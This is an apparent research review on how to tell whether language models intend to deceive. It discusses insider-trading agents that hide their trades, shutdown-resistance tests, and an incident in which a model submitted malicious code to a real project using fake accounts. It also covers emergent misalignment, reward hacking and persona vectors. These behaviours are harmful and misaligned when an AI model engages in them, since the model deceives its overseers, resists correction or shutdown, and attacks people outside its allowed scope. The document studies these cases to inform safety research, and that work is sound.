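The formal account mainly makes the explanation precise. Under it, "it meant to hide the trade" implies something specific about what the agent would have done if the trade were certain to stay hidden, and we can distinguish what the agent intended from what it merely caused. But the behavioral version applies to almost anything that adapts to changes, though Ward and colleagues consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

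### From intention to deception

To deceive the manager, the agent must also believe that what it says is false or misleading. Thormann argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions based on behavior alone can't reliably separate deception from error. Suppose a model comes to believe from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, and persuades a user that there is. The user ends up with a false belief, which may even serve the model's goal of satisfying users, but this is error rather than deception because the model believes the claim itself.

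Thormann avoids the dispute over whether models have minds by defining generalized beliefs and desires. These are states that work together to cause behavior that tends to bring about the desired outcome if the believed proposition is true. They must also be separable, so that the same belief can lead to different behavior when it is combined with a different desire. Even a thermostat with an adjustable target has simple states of this kind. By this standard, the trading agent strategically deceives the manager if four conditions hold:

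- Its answer causes the manager to believe something false.
- The agent has a generalized belief that it is false.
- It has a generalized desire for the manager to believe it.
- It answers as it does because of that desire and a generalized belief that the answer will have this effect.

A thermostat can't meet these conditions, because it has no states that concern what anyone else believes. The definition also gives researchers separate states to look for. The model's history still matters, because Thormann requires that design, training or some other selection process gave the states their functions. The duplicate of the agent's network discussed earlier, which arose by chance, would therefore not be deceiving anyone. The definition also wouldn't satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), who deny in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models can plausibly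 have the kinds of intentions that meaningful speech requires.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it. In Bratman's sense, accepting a proposition means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent when preparing a defense and still doubt it at home. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can change with the practical stakes.

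A probe trained to separate statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false could respond to both belief and acceptance. Acceptances also guide behavior, fit together to some degree and occur across many subjects, so they can meet much of the usual standard for belief. The distinction matters when judging whether the trading agent lied, because lying requires disbelieving what one says. If a probe shows that the agent treats "I relied on public data" as true, the agent might sincerely believe the statement or might have adopted it as the official story for this conversation.

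To tell which, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. For example, they could offer the agent a bet on whether the tip affected its purchase, or ask it to help an auditor who has no power to punish it. Friedman and Duede recommend studying behavior this way first, then using the results to decide what to look for inside the model. They suggest varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

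They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to find objects in the dark and to communicate. Researchers had learned a lot about how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realized only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produces signals that cover less of the body. When the researchers tested these smaller signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

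The argument is convincing as advice about where to start, but it doesn't show that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research project, so a probe trained on cases where the two differ might still work. Behavior can't settle every case either, because an agent that suspects a test may behave the same way in all the varied contexts, and the program that looks up stored answers could pass any test whose answers it had stored.

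### If the intent belongs to a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, beliefs and desires belong to the character, and the model produces whatever the character would say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises the possibility that the model is playing a role in the best-known simulated trading experiment, where the prompt casts it as a trading bot called Alpha. If so, Alpha may deceive its boss without the model deceiving anyone, just as an actor who speaks a liar's lines isn't lying to the audience.

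There are signs that models treat some of these scenarios as fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach, it described snapping to attention and keeping its face calm before it gave a false answer. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. But a model that judges a scenario artificial when asked may not have considered whether it was artificial while playing its part.

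The role-play view changes whose aim explains the denial more than it weakens the explanation. If we ask why a character in a novel lies to her husband, "she wants to hide her debts" is a good answer even though she doesn't exist, because the author had her aim in mind and wrote the dialogue to fit. Similarly, "Alpha meant to hide the trade" can explain the word "No" if the network represents Alpha's aim and that representation helps determine the answer. The representation would be as real as any other state of the network, and researchers could test its effects in the same way.

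The guarantee test can't distinguish the two cases. If Alpha knew that the boss would never find out, Alpha would have no reason to lie, so a model that played Alpha well would answer "Yes". A model that wanted to hide the trade for its own purposes would also answer "Yes". To separate them, we would have to change something that matters to the performance but not to the character, or the reverse, as the table's test does by telling the model that the role-play is over.

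The explanation applies to fewer situations if the intent belongs only to Alpha, the character the model is playing. We should then expect concealment when the prompt calls for a character like Alpha, but perhaps not when the same model plays a scrupulous accountant. If the intent is the model's own, we might expect it to conceal rule-breaking in other jobs too. But the role-play view is less reassuring when the tools are real, because a character's intent to trade on a tip can then cause a real purchase, and the manager who reads the denial doesn't know it is role-play.

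## Experiments that test intent against rival explanations

An experiment supports the claim that the agent meant to hide the trade only if some other explanation of its denial predicts different behavior. The agent might have a habit of answering "No", it might be continuing a story about a dishonest trader, or random sampling might have selected an answer the network ranked second. Researchers have tested explanations like these against intent in simulated trading, models that resist being shut down, and replays of an attack on a real person's software project. The prediction based on intent held in some of these cases and failed in others.

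### The original trading study

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known trading agent. GPT-4 played an AI investment manager at a fictional firm that needed better results, and a colleague passed it a tip about a merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing this when it reported to its manager, although the prompt never told it to lie.

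Shkolnikov accepts that the fictional trader behaved deceitfully but doubts that this reveals an intent of GPT-4's own. The prompt supplied the role and the objective, and changing its framing from permissive to strongly discouraging substantially changed how often the agent made the trade. Scheurer and colleagues also drew tokens at random and recorded only the output, so they could not tell whether GPT-4 had ranked the false report above the true one. Once an evasive sentence was in the transcript, it became part of the input for later replies, so one unlucky draw could have started a cover-up that those replies continued.

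### Four ways to misread a lie

Shkolnikov's coin-flipping device, described earlier, trades on inside information and then denies it in a quarter of runs. Weighting each coin to come up the wrong way 90% of the time raises that to 81%, but the device still doesn't select the denial for its effect on anyone. The runs in which it hasn't traded show this, because it denies trading exactly as often in those runs as when it has traded, and otherwise reports a trade that never happened.

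Shkolnikov names four errors that researchers can make when they infer deceptive intent from behavior:

| Error | What researchers observe | What they conclude too quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A model reports a choice or a reason when asked | The choice or reason existed before the question |
| Selection misattribution | The model outputs a falsehood | The model ranked the falsehood above the truth |
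| Utility misattribution | The model ranks a falsehood above the truth | It does so because misleading someone has an advantage |
| Emergence misattribution | The model favors falsehoods that have an advantage | The strategy or objective originated in the model |

Shkolnikov tested for these errors in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Open weights let researchers read the scores of the true and false answers before any token is selected.

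### A secret that nobody had chosen

In the first experiment, the prompt gave the models ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The software wrote "DONE" itself, so every run of a given game had the same tokens and the same internal state at this point. If that state contained a secret choice, later answers should agree across runs. Instead, they scattered across all ten options, as expected if a model makes up a choice only when asked for it.

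The models could stick to a secret choice when they had one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When asked in a separate check for the value behind the option, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also picked an option at random and put it into the conversation. The models stuck to it in about 99% of cases, and when asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons.

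Luo and colleagues had found that, over a conversation, a model's answers drift when it is asked about its secret, and interpreted this as a changing belief. Shkolnikov reproduced a similar drift when no choice existed, but the drift almost vanished when the prompt supplied a choice. The drift therefore probably reflects the lack of any choice to report.

This limits how much evidence a confession from the trading agent would provide about its intent. Suppose the manager asks why it denied knowing about the merger, and it replies that it didn't want to be caught. The agent's input now includes the denial and a request to explain it. Its reply might describe the actual reason for the denial or be a plausible story composed afterwards.

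### Answers that the model ranked second

The second experiment gave the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked counting questions, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings, where nobody stood to gain from a wrong answer. The sampling settings often ruled out the lower-ranked answer, so the false answer could be sampled in only 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false. If that rate applies to each model separately, about 5% of Gemma's answers and 1% of Qwen's were false overall.

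An external random selector that had no information about the log returned false answers about 53% of the time, even though the models preferred the true answer in most states. Someone reading only the transcripts could have suspected the models of lying.

This rival explanation is easy to check for the trading agent. If "No" scored well above "Yes" before selection, chance doesn't explain the denial. But a high score for "No" doesn't establish an intent to mislead, because the model might have got the facts wrong.

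### What the manager already knows

Shkolnikov then rebuilt the trading scenario with a fictional trading system called Alpha and a manager called Amy. Both models received a tip and a record of the trade, and were asked whether they had known of the merger in advance. Shkolnikov measured the probability of the concealing answer as a share of the combined probability of the two permitted answers, P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit)), averaged over different versions of the scenario.

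If Alpha conceals the tip to mislead Amy, telling Alpha that Amy already knows should make concealment less attractive, but it wouldn't affect a habit of denial. With payoffs held neutral, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So a fixed habit can't be the complete explanation.

However, the averages combine two kinds of question with very different results. Concealing means answering "No" to questions such as "Did you know about the announcement beforehand?" but "Yes" to questions such as "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?" The table separates the two kinds and also gives the main results for the prompt's persona and strategy.

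| Change to the prompt | Increase in preference for concealment, Gemma | Increase, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Amy doesn't know rather than knows; concealing means "No" | 59 points | 25 points |
| Amy doesn't know rather than knows; concealing means "Yes" | 8 points | 1 point |
| Alpha told to maximize returns; concealing preserves the gains | 12 points | 9 points |
| Alpha told to maximize returns; concealing forfeits the gains | 3 points | 4 points |
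| Strategy of concealment supplied, in addition to objective and circumstances | 48 points | 24 points |

An intent to keep Amy uninformed shouldn't depend this much on which word is used. The experiment also has a confound. The sentence saying that Amy knows repeats the answer to the question, which is that the merger news reached Alpha before it was public. That repetition alone might have made the true answer more likely. A follow-up varied what records Amy held and whether she would read the report, but Shkolnikov found that it could not establish that the prompt affected the answer through Amy's beliefs.

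The persona results are less favorable to intent. The profit-maximizing persona slightly increased concealment even when concealing meant losing the gains. The effect was smaller in that case, as we would expect if the objective partly influenced the model's behavior, but it never reversed. The phrase "maximise quarterly returns" may instead evoke a shady character who hides things even when there is nothing to gain. We can't choose confidently between these explanations because the payoff checks mentioned earlier failed in these same conditions.

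### Whose objective it was

When the prompt told the models that Alpha was fictional and that they would receive a separate experimental score, both Alpha's gains and the model's own score influenced the answers. The score had the larger effect, about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma and 11 versus 3 for Qwen. But the experimenter had supplied both objectives, the two stakes were not comparable in size, and the models represented Alpha's payoff less reliably than the score.

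The last experiment tested whether the models would arrive at Alpha's strategy from its objective and circumstances alone. One prompt gave Alpha only its role. A second added an objective (keep the gains) and the fact that compliance staff would reverse the trade if the report named a non-public source. A third also told Alpha to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. If the objective and circumstances had been enough, the second and third prompts should have produced similar answers, but the answers differed by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut off each line of reasoning before it stated an answer, the gap was still about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

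This comparison can't show that the models failed to work out any deceptive strategy for themselves, because an explicit instruction to conceal something will usually produce more concealment than a motive to conceal it. Shkolnikov concludes only that supplying a motive isn't equivalent to supplying the strategy.

The larger argument is that even a real deceptive mechanism doesn't show that the objective belongs to the model. In every experiment, the objective could have come from the prompt, the training data or the software that runs the agent. Those sources already explain the behavior, so the behavior gives no further reason to think the model has its own objective. Shkolnikov compares such a model to someone who reads out a misleading script written by another person, and who may deceive listeners without having devised the deception.

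The argument is strong against treating a role-play experiment as evidence that models spontaneously develop a wish to deceive, but weaker as an account of whose intent something is. People's objectives also come from somewhere, such as upbringing or biology, and we don't usually conclude that they belong to the source. Shkolnikov cites Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely fits an action and the reason for which someone acts, but that distinction concerns which reason caused the action, not where the reason came from. If training gave the trading agent a lasting aim of hiding its mistakes, "it meant to hide the trade" could be true and could help predict what it will do in other jobs.

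### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported in 2025 that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. It gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

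Self-preservation was the intent-level explanation that attracted most attention. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed that the models were confused about which instruction had priority. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, but none for what to do if the models couldn't do both. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main task.

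If the prompt says that allowing the shutdown comes first, a model that wants to keep running still has a reason to resist, but a model that was only unsure about priorities doesn't. With this clarified prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting entirely. The models also complied every time the user asked for the shutdown itself, even in the middle of the math problems.

This is a good test, and the result matched the prediction based on confusion. The result doesn't rule out every form of self-preservation, because a model with a weak preference for continuing might still follow a clear order. But "it wanted to survive" now needs an exception for clear orders, while the confusion explanation predicted the result without one.

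Palisade's researchers responded with a wider set of tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Several newer models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time. Resistance depended on how clearly the prompt stated the instruction and how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Priority alone does not easily explain this result, since developers' instructions are supposed to take precedence over users'.

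These results weaken the claim that ambiguity explains all shutdown resistance, but they don't establish self-preservation as the cause. A third explanation, a strong tendency to finish the assigned task, fits much of the evidence on both sides. It predicts that a model will resist a shutdown that would interrupt its task but comply when the task is to shut down. It doesn't readily explain why talk of survival affects the model's behavior. Self-preservation explains this better, unless such talk simply prompts the model to play an AI that fears shutdown.

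### Telling a model that its target is real

A similar tendency may explain a more serious case. In a July 2026 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer did not accept it, and according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), nobody was harmed in the real world.

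During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". That suggests the fairly innocent explanation that it wanted to stay within the exercise and mistakenly believed the maintainer was part of it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI did not yet know in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

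Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the innocent explanation by replaying the incident without internet access and with simulated responses to the model's actions. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and then let the model continue. In separate copies of the run, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope.

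If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, the attacks should have declined as the clarifications accumulated. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing or attempting a harmful action as continuing. When they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

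Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though less consistently. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 often attacked in conditions where they said the maintainer was real. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a clear gap when asked about harm, but at most a slight one when asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in these replays.

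### Which beliefs the replays count against

More information about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but not its attack rate. This counts most directly against the claim that the model attacked only because it lacked that information.

It also counts against the explanation that Mythos 5 wanted the flag and saw the attack as a way to get it. That explanation doesn't depend on whether the maintainer was real. But one of the 16 clarifications stated that this route would not reach the flag, so the explanation holds only if the model disregarded this as well.

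But the replays don't show that Mythos 5 believed, while it was attacking, that it was harming a real person. The deferred-commitment problem applies here too, because the researchers questioned a separate copy of the run, and a question about harm might lead a model to form a judgment that it never forms while working. Models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning in only 11 to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. The belief that an attack would cause harm might therefore have been available to Mythos 5 without affecting what it did.

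Järviniemi and colleagues favor a different explanation, motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusions that would make it acceptable to continue. Ordinary incompetence would produce mistakes in both directions, and more of them in weaker models. But when asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, and every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in the 25 runs and judged that the evidence suggested a real maintainer in 18, was neutral in 6 and suggested a simulated one in only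 1.

Motivated reasoning is itself an intent-level explanation, since it attributes an aim (finishing the task) that shapes what the model concludes. Järviniemi and colleagues did not separately test a simpler rival. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 may have been following the written plan by default unless instructed to stop. This would explain why a direct prohibition made a large difference and facts about the maintainer made none, but not why the justifications all favored the attack. Researchers could compare the two explanations by keeping the clarifications and deleting the plan. If the attacks stopped, the written plan would have been their main cause. If Mythos 5 came up with the attack again without the plan, and still found reasons to think the maintainer was simulated, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

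The replays were simulations, but Mythos 5 mentioned in only 9% of them that its tools might be simulated. Such suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although models don't write down everything that affects what they do.

### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty". The accounts are better evidence of an intent to mislead than anything Mythos 5 said, because they had no obvious purpose except to make the maintainer believe that other people wanted the code accepted. But we can't tell from them whether the model thought the maintainer was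 a real person or a character in the exercise.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents of its own, in which Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It first attributed them mainly to operational failures and to Claude's belief that the targets were simulated. By September it had found a fourth incident and concluded that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

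Anthropic's replays show that a belief-based explanation can succeed for one model and fail for another. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but behaved much as before, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains the attack poorly. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, as expected if it had attacked because it thought it was allowed to.

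Unambiguous evidence stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but 16 clarifications did not stop it in AISI's experiment. These results need not conflict, because the incidents and the edits differed, and AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary of a plan already in progress. In both studies, moderate evidence changed what Mythos 5 acknowledged much more than what it did.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why later models behave better. In a wider AISI evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the models have improved or have become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic gives more credit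 to training, partly because adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations' reports on the July incident differ on the same point. Both explanations predict a low attack rate when models suspect a test, so a low rate under those conditions can't settle the disagreement.

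### Anecdotes about apes and models

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warned against reading too much intent into cases like these. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe was said to have signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have been inventing a name for the swan, or naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with another chimpanzee, Nim, later studied recordings and concluded that many of Nim's signs imitated what the trainers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming likewise attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for.

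The criticism fits the first reports of shutdown resistance well, because a clearer instruction removed much of the behavior that people had attributed to a wish to survive. It applies equally to charitable explanations. Anthropic's early claim that Claude attacked because it believed it was in a simulation also inferred a mental state from what the model had written, and also needed revision.

An anecdote can still be worth acting on. The July incident was a single episode, but without it AISI would have had nothing to replay. Safety also doesn't always depend on intent. Shkolnikov discusses a definition of AI deception from Park and colleagues, under which a system is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it believes or wants anything. That definition is enough for deciding whether to disconnect a system from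 the internet, but not for predicting whether the behavior will stop when the prompt changes.

To test the trading agent fairly, researchers would first write down rival explanations, such as that it wants to keep the manager from finding out, or that it denies every accusation. They would then change something that should matter under only one of them. For example, they could tell the agent that nobody will read its reply, as suggested earlier, which should make no difference if it denies out of habit. Shkolnikov's follow-up included a similar sentence, along with control sentences about unrelated quarterly figures to detect any effect of the extra text alone. Researchers would also have to confirm that the agent had registered the change. The follow-up's first run failed at this step, so it provided no evidence for either explanation.

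## Internal states that researchers label as intents

Researchers have found patterns in language models' activations that they call "toxic persona", "evil" and "sycophancy". Adding or removing one of these patterns can change a model's behavior on many subjects at once. This is good evidence for coarse descriptions, because one short label can replace a long list of activations. However, these broad effects don't show that researchers have given the pattern the right label.

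### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 examples. Each paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice and lying about facts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to a set of open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were misaligned. The rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

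They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but its users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset led to broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

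The teaching control used the same answers as the harmful dataset. "Writes code with security holes" describes both datasets, while "harms a user who didn't ask for it" describes only the harmful one, so the first description can't explain why only the harmful dataset made the model misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for teaching material, insecure code makes sense as an answer without malicious intent, so training on it doesn't push the model towards malice.

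The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers didn't. For example, after training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

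Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found the effect with reinforcement learning, which gives a model a score for each answer instead of an answer to copy. A score contains far less information than a written answer, but rewarding wrong answers in one subject still caused misalignment in others. The researchers suggest that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

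### Did the purpose matter, or the wording?

A model can learn a user's purpose only from text, so when the teaching control gave the insecure code an innocent purpose, it also surrounded every insecure answer with phrases about classes and legitimate use. The model might have learned to misbehave only when such phrases are present. If so, it would seem aligned on the standard test questions, which don't contain them, whether or not the innocent purpose had made any difference.

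Dubiński and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1. They put the standard questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials, and the prompt also stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on the teaching dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this prompt and almost never without it. When asked about gender roles, one of them replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers, with or without the prompt. The purpose stated in the prompt was innocent, so an explanation based on purpose alone doesn't predict the misaligned answers. However, GPT-4o models trained on the teaching dataset gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching prompt.

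There is stronger evidence that wording matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models for their names, using the answer format from the Hitler examples. With no system prompt, the models almost never said "Hitler", whereas models trained without the role-play instruction did so 31% of the time. Repeating the instruction brought the rate close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also made some of the models say "Hitler" at substantial rates, though it should have prevented this if they were responding to what the instruction meant. When the researchers trained with a different instruction, though, only very similar wording brought the answer back.

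There is also some evidence for purpose. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt appeared in the test, 18.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was only 3.1% after training on answers with written reasoning, which can include a remark that the user wants a wrong answer. This fits the idea that an innocent reason limits what a model learns from a bad act. But most of the improvement didn't depend on the reasoning text, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the answers written after it.

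The purpose of an act could affect how strongly a model generalizes from it, while the wording affects where the misbehavior shows up. Either way, a description in terms of insecure code is too narrow, because models trained on the teaching dataset express extreme views on unrelated subjects when the right cue is present, as emergently misaligned models do. We therefore still need a coarse description of what they learned, but we can't assume that "malicious intent" is the right one.

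### When cheating is allowed

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 when they trained models by reinforcement learning in a setting close to Anthropic's own production training. The models learned reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how tasks are graded. Dubiński and colleagues report that this led to misalignment on other tasks. When the training prompt said that such hacks were acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that text used early in training teaches models to associate cheating with misaligned behavior, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association.

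On this view, "exploited the grader" is too coarse a description to predict what a model will generalize, because it covers both permitted and forbidden hacks. Describing why the model exploited the grader, or at least whether it had permission, separates the two.

The doubt about wording applies here too. The later tests didn't include the permission, so they might have missed some misalignment that a similar prompt would bring out. Dubiński and colleagues didn't repeat the reinforcement learning, but they trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it produced itself, which is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. With the exact training prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Less closely matched prompts had no such effect on the model trained on its own answers. So this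 kind of training seems to remove some of the hidden misalignment, but not all.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also took models that had learned to hack and gave them additional safety training on chat-like prompts. The models' misalignment disappeared in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in some evaluations where the models acted as agents. A firm that tested its trading agent only by asking it questions could miss this kind of problem.

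### Features that stand for characters

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. Then they proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
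3. They steered the model with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They named those ten, mainly by reading the texts that activated them most.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get around safety training by asking a model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one across the datasets the team compared.

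The feature could give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation had already risen substantially, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

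Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the malicious characters, because they make bad answers more likely, and this also brought out the rest of those characters' behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports this idea. In it, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open-weight models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering single features. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

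"Malicious persona" is still an imperfect name for what changed. Several of the ten features had to do with sarcasm or satire, and others with fiction in general. A "sarcasm in fiction" feature was especially active in models trained on obviously wrong advice. These models also gave more absurd answers, so their persona might be more comic than criminal. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a satire feature did cause factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of behavior matched the effects of any one feature.

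A persona also differs from an intent. The explanation "The agent meant to keep the manager from learning about the tip" specifies the agent's aim and whom it wanted to mislead. A toxic persona feature, if the label is right, represents only the kind of speaker who might have such aims. It might help explain why the trading agent was willing to deceive its manager, but something else in the network would have to represent the tip, the manager and the purchase.

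### Directions for traits

Also in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in work with Anthropic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains how to find one. For the trait "evil", researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it. A second model scores the responses and rejects those that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior. As with the refusal directions described earlier, the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses. Adding it during a later run makes the model act more evil. Researchers also use persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning and to filter out training data that would strengthen an unwanted trait.

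Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four such vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its earlier versions. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from very early versions still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the corresponding vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. So a coarse label such as "evil" can remain useful across versions of a model even when the direction it refers to changes considerably.

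Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona only as a tendency to behave in a certain way, which they measure with a description and a scoring guide. Citing the "evil" vector to explain a cruel answer is therefore as uninformative as citing a disposition to deny to explain a denial, unless the vector predicts something beyond the responses used to find it.

The same label may also correspond to different directions in one model. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which persona the model has adopted. Probes and steering vectors made for the ordinary assistant persona may therefore work less well when the model adopts another. This would be a serious problem for a detector of deceptive intent, since a model is most likely to depart from the assistant persona in the cases where the detector is needed.

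### The history of the refusal direction

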